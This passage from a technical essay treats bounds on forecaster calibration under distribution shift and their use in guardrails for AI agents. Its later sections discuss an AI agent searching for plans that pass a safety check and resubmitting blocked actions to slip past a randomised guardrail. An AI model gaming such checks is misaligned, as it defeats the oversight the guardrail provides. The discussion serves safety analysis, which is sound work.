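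Correia and Louizos bound how far coverage can fall short when new scores are distributed differently from past ones. Averaged over all possible coverage targets, the gap between promised and actual coverage is at most the Wasserstein distance between the past and new scores, multiplied by the highest density of the past scores. Computing that distance requires the answers for the new cases. Their second bound doesn't need these answers, because the true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all the labels. For a yes-or-no question, these are the scores of the two answers, so the second bound amounts to replacing each missing answer with its extremes, as Manski does.

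They then looked for weights on the past cases that make the second bound as small as possible. With a target of 90%, this is how the sets performed before and after weighting:

| New images | Coverage before | Coverage after | Labels per set before | Labels per set after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, mild corruption | 78.7% | 92.7% | 2.7 | 17.8 |
| ImageNet photographs, medium corruption | 58.7% | 89.4% | 3.3 | 72.2 |
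| ImageNet photographs, severe corruption | 29.8% | 74.7% | 3.3 | 151.4 |
| Wildlife photographs with a natural shift | 79.6% | 85.2% | 24.4 | 37.5 |

The corrupted images are ordinary ImageNet photographs with effects such as fog or noise added, so even the severe cases are distorted versions of familiar inputs. The wildlife photographs, from a collection called iWildCam, are the closest in this group to new inputs, and the weights recovered about half of the lost coverage on them. The improvements in all four rows are empirical results that the bound doesn't guarantee. Under severe corruption, the sets would have needed 339 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels to reach 90% coverage, even with the right answers used to set the threshold.

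Siahkali and colleagues derive a guarantee with the same structure as the (2K + L) bound. They have new images without labels, so they set the threshold by treating the classifier's own guesses as correct. The coverage on the new images is then at least

target coverage − loss on past images − Lipschitz constant × Wasserstein distance

The loss measures the classifier's errors and near-errors on past images, and the Lipschitz constant bounds how fast the classifier's margin between the true label and the best rival can change. If the target is 80%, the loss 0.1 and the last term 0.2, the guaranteed coverage is 50%. With the same target, it falls to zero once the loss and the last term add up to 0.8.

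The experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs, with the images' appearance altered and noise added. At a target of 80%, coverage on the digits was 78% with weak noise, 51% with stronger noise and 33% with the strongest. The guarantee was conservative, staying below the actual coverage throughout and falling along with it. But the curves that tracked coverage this way used labels from the altered images to measure the loss there, and an analyst whose questions are unresolved has no such labels.

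The guarantee assumes that each label is as common as before and that the images with each label shift by a limited distance. Siahkali and colleagues think an engineer knows that limit in advance, since physical constraints restrict how much a sensor's readings can change. That is reasonable for a camera in bad weather, but no physical constraint limits changes in what makes institutions last, so someone analyzing a forecaster has no comparable basis for setting the limit.

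Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that if no score moves by more than η between past and new cases, adding η to the threshold restores the guarantee. A threshold of 0.7 becomes 0.8 with η = 0.1 and 1 with η = 0.3, at which point the prediction set contains every label. They suggest taking η from prior knowledge or extra validation data, or varying it to see how conservative the sets become. The validation data would have to be new cases with known answers, which target questions lack, so only prior knowledge and varying η are available for them.

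## Bounds from consistency between forecasts and disagreement between models

The analyst can also ask the forecaster questions beyond the target questions and compare its answers with one another. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives less, we know before the first match that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though not which one.

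### A question and its negation

Suppose the analyst asks the forecaster each target question A and, separately, its negation not-A, and gets the forecasts p and q. Exactly one of the two resolves yes, so the frequency of yes over all the questions and negations together is one half. The average forecast over the same set is half the average of p + q. The two therefore differ by half the average of p + q − 1. The ECE averages the gaps at each forecast without letting them cancel, so it can't be smaller than this overall difference:

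ECE ≥ ½ · |average of (p + q − 1)|

If the forecaster gives 0.6 to every question and 0.6 to every negation, its ECE on the combined set is at least 0.1, however the questions resolve. If the two forecasts sum to 1.05 on average, the bound is 0.025, about as large as the running example's entire error on its resolved questions.

Other logical relations work the same way. An institution that survives until 2130 must also survive until 2080. If the forecasts average 0.7 for the later date and 0.5 for the earlier one, the errors on the two sets of questions must average at least 0.1.

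The bound can be interpreted in terms of betting. If the forecasts for A and not-A are both 60%, someone who treats them as prices can sell a one-dollar bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out exactly one dollar. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves that for any set of logically related questions, provided the forecasts take finitely many values, the smallest average calibration error compatible with the forecasts equals the largest average profit per question that a bettor can guarantee. The bettor may stake at most one dollar on each question, and the stake may depend only on the forecast for that question.

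This lower bound covers the questions and their negations together. If 60% of the events happen, the forecasts of 0.6 for the original questions are perfectly calibrated and those for the negations are off by 0.2. Kato shows that the forecasts for the negations cannot raise the lower end of the range for the original questions alone unless the analyst assumes something about the negations. For example, if the forecasts for the negations have an ECE of at most 0.05, those for the original questions must have an ECE of at least 0.15. Without such an assumption, the range for the original questions is still 0 to 0.6.

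A consistency check can also compare two forecasters. If their average probabilities on the same questions are 0.8 and 0.6, the frequency of yes can't match both, so at least one has an ECE of 0.1 or more. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) call two models mutually calibrated if some joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes would make both calibrated. They use a weaker but better-calibrated model to correct a stronger one, and prove that a guaranteed improvement is possible exactly when the two are not mutually calibrated.

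### Why violations and miscalibration come apart

Violations in opposite directions can cancel. If half the pairs get 0.6 and 0.6 and the other half get 0.4 and 0.4, p + q − 1 averages zero, so the bound is zero. In this case the analyst can recover a positive bound by treating the 0.6 and 0.4 forecasts separately. A bettor who sells at 0.6 and buys at 0.4 makes ten cents per question on every pair, so the ECE is at least 0.1.

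In other cases the cancellation is genuine. Kato describes a forecaster that gives A a probability of 0 or 1 and is always right, but gives not-A a probability of 0.5 every time, so every pair sums to 0.5 or 1.5. If A happens half the time, both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Counting violations or averaging their size would overstate the calibration error that can be proved from the forecasts. In a variant with two more kinds of pair, the forecasts are on average 3/16 away from the nearest consistent ones, but the calibration error that can be proved from them is only 1/16.

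The case where the forecaster passes the check matters more for safety. Suppose the running example's forecaster gives the negations of its target questions 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Every pair sums to 1, so it passes perfectly. Its ECE on the target questions is still 0 in world A and 0.18 in world B, and it could be as high as 0.74. The forecasts are identical in all these worlds, so comparing them with each other cannot show which world is the actual one. Consistency checks can raise the lower bound on ECE, but the upper bound for the target questions has to come from the assumptions in the earlier sections.

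Like the ECE, the sharp version of the lower bound can jump when forecasts change slightly. In Kato's first example, if the forecasts for not-A move from 0.5 to 0.499 when the forecast for A is 0, and to 0.501 when it is 1, the bound rises from zero to just over 0.25. Kato avoids this by making the bettor's stakes change gradually with the forecast, as the weights do in the smooth calibration error. The resulting bound is lower, but it is positive whenever the sharp one is.

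### Consistency checks on real models

Kato tested four models that sort short texts into categories, such as news articles by topic. The study asked each model whether a text belonged to a category and, separately, whether it did not, along with related questions. It then collected a full sample for seven of the eight combinations of model and data set. All seven lower bounds on calibration error were positive, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194, and they hold jointly with 95% confidence. Because the correct categories were known, Kato could also estimate the calibration error directly, and the bounds were about half to nine tenths of those estimates. Checking consistency alone thus detected much of these models' miscalibration, but it might detect none in a model trained to be consistent.

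Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. They ran ten logical checks on forecasters built from the language models of the time, using questions that had since resolved. The results varied widely by check. One check requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of A and B. Violations of it correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

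Such correlations come from resolved questions, so relying on them for questions a century ahead assumes that the relationship carries over. They are also weak evidence about a forecaster optimised for consistency. Paleka and colleagues point out that always answering 50% passes several of the checks. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one check, the model became more consistent on that check but did not reliably improve in accuracy or on the other checks.

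### The law of total probability

A more demanding check concerns facts that the forecaster has to infer. By the law of total probability, the probability of an event X is the average of its probabilities given each possible state z of some hidden fact, weighted by how likely each state is:

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z)

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven current language models obey the law of total probability without special training. LawZero's Scientist AI, whose training objective penalises inconsistencies of this kind, prompted the study. In one item, three news sources with known track records report on whether a textile plant will close. One of them, a gazette, is either careful or careless. Given the records, the correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall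 probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307. Each model estimated each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

The table shows the gap, in log-odds, between each model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other probabilities. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash also asked some items in three wordings, to separate persistent inconsistency from variation due to phrasing.

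| Model | Average gap | Persistent part of the gap | Average error against the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The persistent part is a root mean square, so it gives large gaps more weight and can exceed the average gap. It is clearly above zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, and the estimates rest on just 83 comparisons per model. GPT and DeepSeek are off by less than two percentage points on average. Nearly all the models were consistent on items that amounted to a calculation with stated numbers. They did worst on claims with several linked parts and evidence described only in words such as "usually", where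 the average gap ranged from 0.16 for GPT to 0.80 for Haiku.

Within every model, items with larger gaps also had larger errors against the true probability, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, because when two routes to the same probability disagree, at least one must be wrong. A large gap is therefore a useful warning about an individual answer, but a small gap is much weaker evidence that the answer is accurate. GPT's answers were on average within 0.08 of each other but 0.34 from the truth, though some of that error reflects how a model turns "usually" into a number.

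None of these figures is a calibration error. The last column measures distance from the true probability, and a forecaster can be calibrated without being close to it. The gaps can't be used in the lower bound either, because Kato's theorem covers only unconditional questions, while the law of total probability multiplies forecasts. The average gap also ignores sign, so it counts violations that might cancel. An analyst could get a valid bound by asking for the probability of "X and z" for each state z, since these forecasts must add up to the forecast for X. With two states and an average discrepancy of 0.15, the errors on the three sets of questions must average at least 0.05.

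### Searching for a rival model

A second way to use forecasts without answers does give an upper limit, though only on the classification error, the share of wrong yes-or-no answers. On the target questions, it equals

error on the resolved questions + (disagreement with the truth on the target questions − disagreement with the truth on the resolved questions)

By definition, a model's error on the target cases equals its error on the resolved cases plus the increase in its disagreement with the truth from the resolved cases to the target cases. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace the unknown truth with a rival model, trained to agree with the original model on the resolved cases and disagree with it as much as possible on the target cases. The increase in disagreement between the two models is the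 disagreement discrepancy. If it is at least as large as the increase in disagreement with the truth, then the resolved error plus the discrepancy, plus a margin for sampling error, is an upper limit on the target error. The margin is about 0.11 with 1,000 cases of each kind and 99% confidence.

The bound depends on which rival functions the search may consider. If any function qualifies and the supports of the resolved and target cases don't overlap, some rival agrees with the model on every resolved case and disagrees with it on every target case, which is the two-world argument again. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only rivals that are linear in a neural network's learned features or its final outputs. They argue that the truth was not chosen to disagree with the model, so the worst of these rivals should disagree with it more on the target cases than the truth does.

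In the running example, the bound depends heavily on what information rivals may use. If a forecast of 0.5 counts as a no, the forecaster is wrong on 28.4% of its resolved questions. If rivals may use only the forecast, each one disagrees with the forecaster equally often on the resolved and century-ahead questions, because the mix of forecasts is the same in both sets. The discrepancy is then zero and the bound is 0.284, which is false in world B, where the true error is 0.44. If rivals may also use the horizon, the search will find the rule "answer as the forecaster does up to fifty years ahead, and yes beyond that". This rule agrees with the forecaster on every resolved question and disagrees on the 60% of century-ahead questions forecast at 0.5 or below, so the bound rises to at least 0.884, which is true in both worlds but nearly useless.

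### Leaving the overlap out of the search

When resolved and target cases overlap, the rival has to both agree and disagree with the model on the same kind of case. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, found that this makes the rival more pessimistic than necessary. Their overlap-aware version counts disagreement only outside the overlap. In practice, they train a classifier to tell target cases from resolved ones, then weight the disagreement on each target case by the classifier's probability that it is a target case.

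The method needs two assumptions. Inside the overlap, the model must be wrong no more often on target cases than on resolved ones. Outside it, the truth's discrepancy must be no larger than the largest discrepancy the search finds among rivals in its class. The analyst can't check either assumption without the target answers.

Mishra and Liu compared the two versions on standard image datasets with various kinds of shift and known answers. Each bound was meant to hold with 99% probability.

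| Method | Average distance from the true accuracy | Share of cases where the bound held |
|---|---|---|
| Original, rivals use the learned features | 0.284 | 100% |
| Original, rivals use the final outputs | 0.153 | 98.9% |
| Overlap-aware, learned features | 0.254 | 98.9% |
| Overlap-aware, final outputs | 0.119 | 93.4% |
| Average confidence of the model | 0.109 | 9.9% |

The overlap-aware bounds are tighter, but the tightest failed in 6.6% of cases instead of the intended 1%. Mishra and Liu suspect that they sometimes overestimated the overlap. The table leaves out networks trained to make source and target representations look alike. For those, the bounds based on final outputs held in only about three quarters of cases, whichever version was used, because such training hides the differences between source and target that a rival would need to exploit.

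The last row is evidence about calibration, because a model's average confidence reliably estimates its accuracy only if the model is calibrated on the target data. Mishra and Liu recalibrated every model on source data, but in about 90% of cases average confidence on the target data was still too high, by 12 percentage points on average. Calibration error is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so it averaged at least 0.12 in those cases.

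For century-ahead questions, which the classifier recognises with near certainty, every weight is about 1 and the method reduces to the original.

The search may also miss the worst rival, which would make the bound too low. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the training objectives in earlier work can cause this error, even with unlimited data, when there are more than two possible answers. The paper's new objective found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 comparisons. The original objective is equivalent to the new one for yes-or-no questions, so this flaw doesn't affect the forecasts discussed here. But bounds from both objectives failed more often than permitted when the permitted failure rate was small.

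### From classification error to calibration error

A bound on classification error constrains calibration only weakly, since forecasts can become much worse calibrated without crossing one half. Even if the running example's forecaster never picks the wrong side on the target questions, its ECE is exactly 0.26, because its forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are each off by 0.1, those of 0.3 and 0.7 by 0.3, and those of 0.5 by 0.5. If the analyst can show only that the classification error is at most 0.40, the ECE can be as high as 0.58. This happens when every question forecast at 0.1 or 0.9 resolves the unexpected way and all the others resolve the way the forecaster picked. The bound still helps a little, since the ECE could be as high as 0.74 with no assumption.

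A more direct approach would search for rival outcome probabilities instead of rival answers, looking for the function η(x) that fits the resolved answers and gives the forecaster the largest ECE on the target questions. Two earlier methods already amount to such a search. Assuming a Lipschitz constant L allows every function that changes no faster than L, and the three log-odds models were three functions that fit the same two frequencies. The analyst would have to assume that the true η gives an ECE no larger than the worst function in the chosen class does. The high success rates in the table are not evidence for that assumption, because they come from tests of classification error on images.

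## Using the bounds in safety decisions

Suppose an agency will use the running example's forecaster on the target questions only if its ECE there is at most 0.10. The agency can decide from the bounds if both are on the same side of 0.10. If frequencies shift by at most L·d = 0.02 between resolved and target questions, the ECE is between 0.008 and 0.044, and the agency can accept the forecaster. If they shift by at most L·d = 0.1, the ECE is between 0 and 0.124, so the forecaster may or may not meet the limit.

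### Informative, narrow and valid ranges

A narrow range may not settle whether a forecaster meets the agency's limit. A range from 0.09 to 0.11 has values on both sides of the limit, while a range from 0.15 to 0.74 is enough to reject the forecaster because every value in it exceeds the limit. Consistency checks can also justify a rejection before any question resolves. A forecaster that gives 0.6 to every question and 0.7 to every negation has an ECE of at least 0.15 on the combined set however the questions resolve, so it fails the limit on that set. The decision also depends on the limit, since the range from 0 to 0.124 would satisfy an agency that tolerated 0.15.

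A range is valid if it contains the true value, and an informative range can be invalid. In world B, where no institution survives the century, the ECE is 0.18, which lies outside the narrow range from 0.008 to 0.044. Stronger assumptions settle more decisions but also produce more ranges that miss the true value, in line with the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) tested this on 53,367 loans with known outcomes from the American platform LendingClub. In each of 20 trials, Mansouri hid about 55% of the outcomes, hiding defaults more often than repayments, so the odds of default were three times as high among hidden loans as among visible ones with the same recorded features. Mansouri then used only the visible outcomes to bound three predictors' average loss over the worst 5% or 10% of all the loans. When Mansouri assumed that the odds differed by a factor of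 less than two, none of the ranges contained the true loss. With the correct factor of three, the ranges contained it in 11 to 14 of the 20 trials, depending on the predictor and tail size, and in 19 or 20 after Mansouri widened them to allow for sampling variation.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

The ECE is an average, so it can be small even when the error on a small group of questions is large. If a group makes up 5% of the questions, an ECE of 0.044 allows an error of 0.044/0.05 = 0.88 within it. Suppose the group consists of all the questions to which the forecaster gives a 1% chance of harm. If every other forecast is perfectly calibrated, 89% of the questions in the group could end in harm. If a group makes up less than 4.4% of the questions, the bound doesn't limit its error, and questions about serious harm may well be rarer than that.

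An analyst who has a separate bound for each forecast should therefore report those bounds as well as the average. In the running example with L·d = 0.02, the separate bounds limit every gap to 0.06, while the ECE bound of 0.044 alone would allow a gap of 0.22 at one of the five forecasts.

Even a separate bound on calibration error for each forecast value averages over all the questions given that forecast. If 1% of the questions forecast at 0.01 are certain to end in harm and the rest are harmless, the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Calibration is enough for someone who encounters these questions at random. But an attacker, or an AI agent searching for a plan that passes a safety check, might be able to pick out the harmful 1%. Protecting against this requires a bound on each question's outcome probability η(x), which a smoothness assumption can provide.

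Suppose an analyst can show that η(x) is within 0.02 of the forecast for every target question. If the forecast is 0.01, the true risk is between 0 and 0.03, so it may be three times the forecast. If the highest acceptable risk is one in a thousand, an analyst with a margin of 0.02 can never show that an action is safe enough, because even a forecast of zero allows a risk of 0.02. To show that an action with a forecast of 0.0005 is safe enough, the analyst needs a margin of at most 0.0005, which is 40 times smaller.

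Such a margin allows almost no extrapolation. With the earlier slope of 0.185 per tenfold increase in horizon, a margin of 0.0005 is used up about two days beyond a year. The frequencies of rare harms probably change much less in absolute terms, but even a slope a hundred times smaller would extend the horizon only to about 1.9 years.

The analyst also has to establish the starting frequency from the resolved questions. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than one case in a thousand, the analyst needs about 3,000 resolved cases of that kind in which the harm never occurred.

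For rare events, it is more natural to limit the ratio between the odds than the difference between the probabilities. Let p be the frequency of yes among resolved questions with given features. Mansouri assumes that the odds of yes among the unresolved questions with the same features are between 1/Γ and Γ times the resolved odds, which puts their frequency between

p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

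With p = 0.5 and Γ = 2, the frequency lies between 1/3 and 2/3. With p = 0.0005 and Γ = 2, it is at most 0.0009995, just under the limit of one in a thousand, so the breakdown value is about 2. Rewording every question as its negation does not change the result. With Γ = 1.5, for example, a frequency of 0.87 can fall to 0.817, which is equivalent to the negated questions' frequency rising from 0.13 to 0.183. The proportional limits that Rambachan and colleagues used for loans do not have this property.

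Mansouri suggests choosing Γ by asking an expert for a plausible range. If the resolved frequency is 0.10 and the expert thinks the unresolved one could be between 0.05 and 0.20, the smallest Γ that allows this range is 2.25.

The odds-ratio model has the same weakness as KL ambiguity sets when p is zero, because the unresolved frequency is then zero for every finite Γ. An analyst can avoid this by replacing the observed zero with an upper confidence limit. After 3,000 harmless cases that limit is about 0.001, and Γ = 2 doubles it to 0.002, so showing that the risk is below one in a thousand would take about 6,000 harmless cases.

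### Rules for acting on a range

When a range for the calibration error is informative, the decision is the same whichever value in the range is the true one. If the range contains the acceptable limit, the decision maker needs a rule for deciding.

Suppose a guardrail, a system that checks actions before they take effect, must allow or block an action that is worth 1 unit. Harm would mean a loss of 100 units, so allowing the action is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below 0.01. The analyst knows only that this probability is between 0 and 0.03. Under the worst-case rule, the guardrail blocks the action because the upper end of the range, 0.03, is above the 0.01 limit.

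Minimax regret also takes into account the benefit lost by blocking. The regret of a choice is how much worse its expected outcome is than that of the best choice for someone who knew the probability. If the guardrail allows the action and the probability is 0.03, the expected harm is 3 units and the benefit is 1, so the regret is 2. If it blocks the action and the probability is 0, the regret is the lost benefit of 1. Under minimax regret, the guardrail chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smaller, so it also blocks here. With harms and benefits like these, it allows an action when the midpoint of the range is below the limit, and here the midpoint, 0.015, is above it.

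A lottery does better by this standard. If the guardrail allows the action with a probability of one third, the largest regret is 2/3, which occurs when the probability of harm is either 0 or 0.03. Manski notes that allowing random choice can improve the performance of minimax regret when the data only partially identify the true state. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), Montiel Olea and colleagues show that there are in general many minimax-regret rules for choices based on sample data, and that randomised rules are a general feature of the criterion. They propose using the rule that randomises for the smallest set of possible data.

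A guardrail that uses a lottery has to draw once per action and store the result. An agent that could resubmit a blocked action five times, with a fresh one-in-three chance each time, would get it through 87% of the time.

These calculations treat the range as known, but with finite data the analyst has to estimate it. A common approach is to solve the problem as if the range were known and then insert the estimates. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) instead derives a rule that minimises the largest expected regret for the actual sample size. The choice between them matters most when sampling error is large compared with the width of the range.

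The next table applies the rules to the agency's decision. We assume that the loss from accepting the forecaster grows as its ECE rises above 0.10, that the loss from rejecting it grows as its ECE falls below 0.10, and that both losses grow at the same rate.

| Assumed L·d | Range of the ECE | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret | Minimax regret with a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.008 to 0.044 | accept | accept | always accept |
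| 0.1 | 0 to 0.124 | reject | accept | accept with probability 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.224 | reject | reject | accept with probability 0.45 |
| no assumption | 0 to 0.74 | reject | reject | accept with probability 0.14 |

All three rules require the analyst to commit to an assumption. The analyst can instead report the breakdown value and leave that judgement to the agency. For the limit of 0.10, the breakdown value is 0.076 for L·d and about 1.48 for Γ in the odds-ratio model. The earlier drop from 0.70 to 0.50 between a month and a year exceeds both, since it is a difference of 0.20 and changes the odds by a factor of 2.3.

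A breakdown value applies only to the exact conclusion it was calculated for. In Mansouri's analysis of past loan applications, one predictor had a lower loss than another over the worst 5% of applicants as long as Γ was no more than about 2.24. Over the worst 10%, the same ranking held only up to about 1.40.

A decision maker can also use a range to change the forecast. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) proposes judging predictors' out-of-sample (OOS) performance by their maximum regret over every situation the researcher considers possible. Under the Brier score, the expected regret of forecast s when the true frequency is c is (s − c)², so the midpoint of the range minimises the maximum regret. In the earlier mix of month-ahead, year-ahead and century-ahead questions, the frequency at forecast 0.7 was between 0.39 and 0.69.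 Replacing 0.7 with the midpoint, 0.54, cuts the largest possible gap between forecast and frequency from 0.31 to 0.15. This helps someone for whom errors in both directions are equally bad. For harms, where the range is 0 to 1, using the midpoint of 0.5 would only lead the guardrail to block everything.

### Whether worst-case rules block too much

If the margin exceeds the limit, a worst-case rule blocks every action, even one with a forecast of zero, so the forecasts have no influence on the decision. Blocking can also do harm, for example when a doctor asks about a dangerous drug interaction and gets no answer. The 100-to-1 cost ratio already makes the limit strict, so acting on the worst value in the range adds a second layer of caution.

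Worst-case rules can also favour useless forecasters, as the no-assumption bound on the ECE did. In the loan data, a predictor that always forecasts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 over the worst 5% of cases, compared with about 0.85 for the fitted models. But over all cases the fitted models are much more accurate, with an average squared error of about 0.135 against 0.25.

The rule can leave many decisions open. In the 20 trials with hidden outcomes, Mansouri ranked two predictors only if their ranges didn't overlap. With the correct Γ of 3, the rule settled 37 of 60 comparisons over the worst 5% of loans and none of 60 over the worst 10%.

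All 37 of those rankings were correct. When Mansouri assumed that hidden loans were like visible ones, the method ranked the predictors in all 120 comparisons and got 16 wrong. Settling the comparisons that the bounds leave unsettled would mean making decisions that the visible outcomes don't support and accepting errors like these.

Switching to minimax regret also gains little. If the lower end of the range is zero, the rule without a lottery allows an action when the upper end is at most twice the limit. For a limit of one in a thousand, the upper end may be 0.002 instead of 0.001, which doesn't help an analyst whose margin is 0.02. With a lottery and no assumptions, the guardrail would allow one action in a thousand. The choice of rule therefore matters much less than the width of the range. If a worst-case rule blocks nearly everything, the analyst needs more information or a better-supported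 assumption.

The objection about the losses from blocking is more serious, because a worst-case rule based only on the risk of acting leaves them out. The analyst needs a range for the risk of each option, and the worst case may be worse for blocking than for acting.

### Guardrails built on predictors

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own, as a guardrail for AI agents. It estimates the probability that a proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold. LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, gives an example in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 30% chance that answering would lead to harm, so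 it withholds the answer. This case is easy because a margin of error of 0.02 would not change the decision. A predicted risk of 0.0005 with a limit of 0.001 is much harder, because the same margin is far larger than the gap between the risk and the limit.

The system is trained to estimate the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating a prior over theories of the world on the data. The prior favours short theories, halving a theory's probability for each additional bit of description. The 2025 paper argues that the predictor gets closer to the posterior with more computing power, so that only computation, not the amount of data, limits its accuracy. Because a real network will not match the posterior exactly, Bengio and colleagues suggest putting a confidence interval around each estimated probability of harm and using a more conservative threshold when the interval is wide.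 This interval covers the network's error in estimating the posterior, but not any difference between the posterior and the true frequency of harm.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the argument formally. Let Pₙ be the posterior and Q the trained predictor. If Q is within δ of Pₙ, a forecast below the limit minus δ guarantees that Pₙ is below the limit. With a limit of 0.001 and δ = 0.0004, a forecast of 0.0005 means that the posterior risk is at most 0.0009. This works even for things nobody can observe, such as another agent's intentions, because whether Pₙ is below the limit is a mathematical fact that depends only on the prior and the data. The predictor can in principle compute it without ever being given the answer to the question.

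This is an advantage for questions that will never resolve, because the predictor has a well-defined target even on century-ahead questions, whereas an ordinary forecaster needs answers to learn from. Bengio and colleagues say that this turns the usual problem of generalising from training to deployment into an optimisation problem. That is true of the gap between Q and Pₙ if, as they assume, the share of deployment queries on which Q is far from Pₙ shrinks to zero with more training. The assumption is about shares of queries, so it has the same weakness as an ECE bound. They acknowledge that with finite training the predictor may be overconfident on some rare queries, and they leave adversarial queries out of scope.

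The guardrail of the 2026 paper withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with staying silent. Using log-odds instead of probabilities makes sense for rare harms, because a rise from one in a million to two in a million counts about as much as a rise from 1/3 to 1/2. But the predictor's error then has to be small compared with the risk itself, so a small δ alone guarantees little. Suppose δ is 0.001 and the predictor gives a risk of 0.0002 whether or not the system answers. The posterior risk could be 0.0012 with an answer and 0.0001 without one, and the guardrail would miss this twelvefold increase in the odds.

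Bengio and colleagues leave open the gap between Pₙ and the world. They say their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, but it defines danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. If the posterior doesn't reflect a hazard, a predictor that causes it may not count as dangerous. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also makes clear that the argument doesn't cover mistakes caused by lack of data.

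The assumption that past and future share causal mechanisms links resolved questions to target questions. Each future event must follow the same mechanism as some past event, as when the same laws of physics apply at all times. Two further assumptions concern the meaning of statements about unobserved facts. The theories that best explain the data must rely on facts about the world and not only on what people have said, and the predictor must interpret the statements as intended. Without these two assumptions, a well-trained predictor might give precise probabilities for the wrong claims.

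Requiring a shared mechanism is a much weaker constraint than it may appear. The three log-odds models in the earlier example all satisfy it, because each applies one rule at every horizon. They fit the resolved frequencies equally well, so the posterior averages their century-ahead frequencies of 0.48, 0.17 and almost zero using their prior weights. Equal weights give about 0.22, and other weights could give almost anything from 0 to 0.48. A Bayesian predictor would report one number where a bound gives a range, and that number depends on the prior much as the smoothness bounds depend on L.

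If a guardrail blocks actions whose risk exceeds one in a thousand, its decision can depend on the prior. Suppose two theories fit all the data equally well, one predicting that an action is certain to cause harm and the other that it is harmless. If they have equal prior weight, the posterior risk is 0.5, and the guardrail blocks the action. If describing the theory that predicts harm takes ten more bits, its prior odds fall by a factor of 1,024, the risk becomes 0.00098, and the guardrail allows the action. Ten bits is little more than one character of text, and the choice of language for writing the theories could easily account for the difference. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and say it remains open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough between theories.

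An analyst could deal with this by computing the risk under several reasonable priors and blocking the action if any of them gives a risk above the limit. The 2025 proposal already treats interpretations of the safety rule similarly, since an action can fail by violating just one plausible interpretation. But it averages over theories of the world, and the average risk can fall below the limit even when a plausible theory predicts disaster.

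Small risks can also add up. If each release carries an independent one-in-a-thousand risk, the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 releases is 63%. Keeping the total below 1% would require a limit of about one in 100,000 per release, and the margins would have to shrink accordingly. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that the guardrail keeps the total risk acceptable under the ideal posterior. They suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the releases in a limited period.

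### Paying to recover missing answers

For some questions, the answer exists but is missing from the analyst's data. Mansouri gives the example of a hospital that wants to test a model for predicting complications but doesn't know what happened to patients who went elsewhere for later care. Linking the hospital's records to those of other providers would fill in the missing outcomes, but at a cost, so the analyst has to decide which outcomes are worth recovering.

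Mansouri measures the value of a missing answer by multiplying two quantities. One is the width of the range that the odds-ratio model allows for the probability of yes. The other is how much the loss beyond a chosen cutoff would differ between a yes and a no. If the forecast is 0.5, the squared error is 0.25 either way, so the answer adds nothing. If the forecast is 0.9, the error is 0.01 for a yes and 0.81 for a no, so the answer may matter a lot. Mansouri proves that, for a fixed predictor and cutoff, recovering answers in decreasing order of value per unit of cost reaches a given precision at the lowest cost.

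Mansouri tested this on the loans with hidden outcomes by recovering about 16% of the hidden ones and measuring how much of the range at a fixed cutoff disappeared:

| Which hidden outcomes to recover first | Median reduction in the range |
|---|---|
| Highest value per unit of cost | 61% |
| Random choice | 16% |
| Least likely to have been visible | 9% |
| Forecast closest to 0.5 | 0% |

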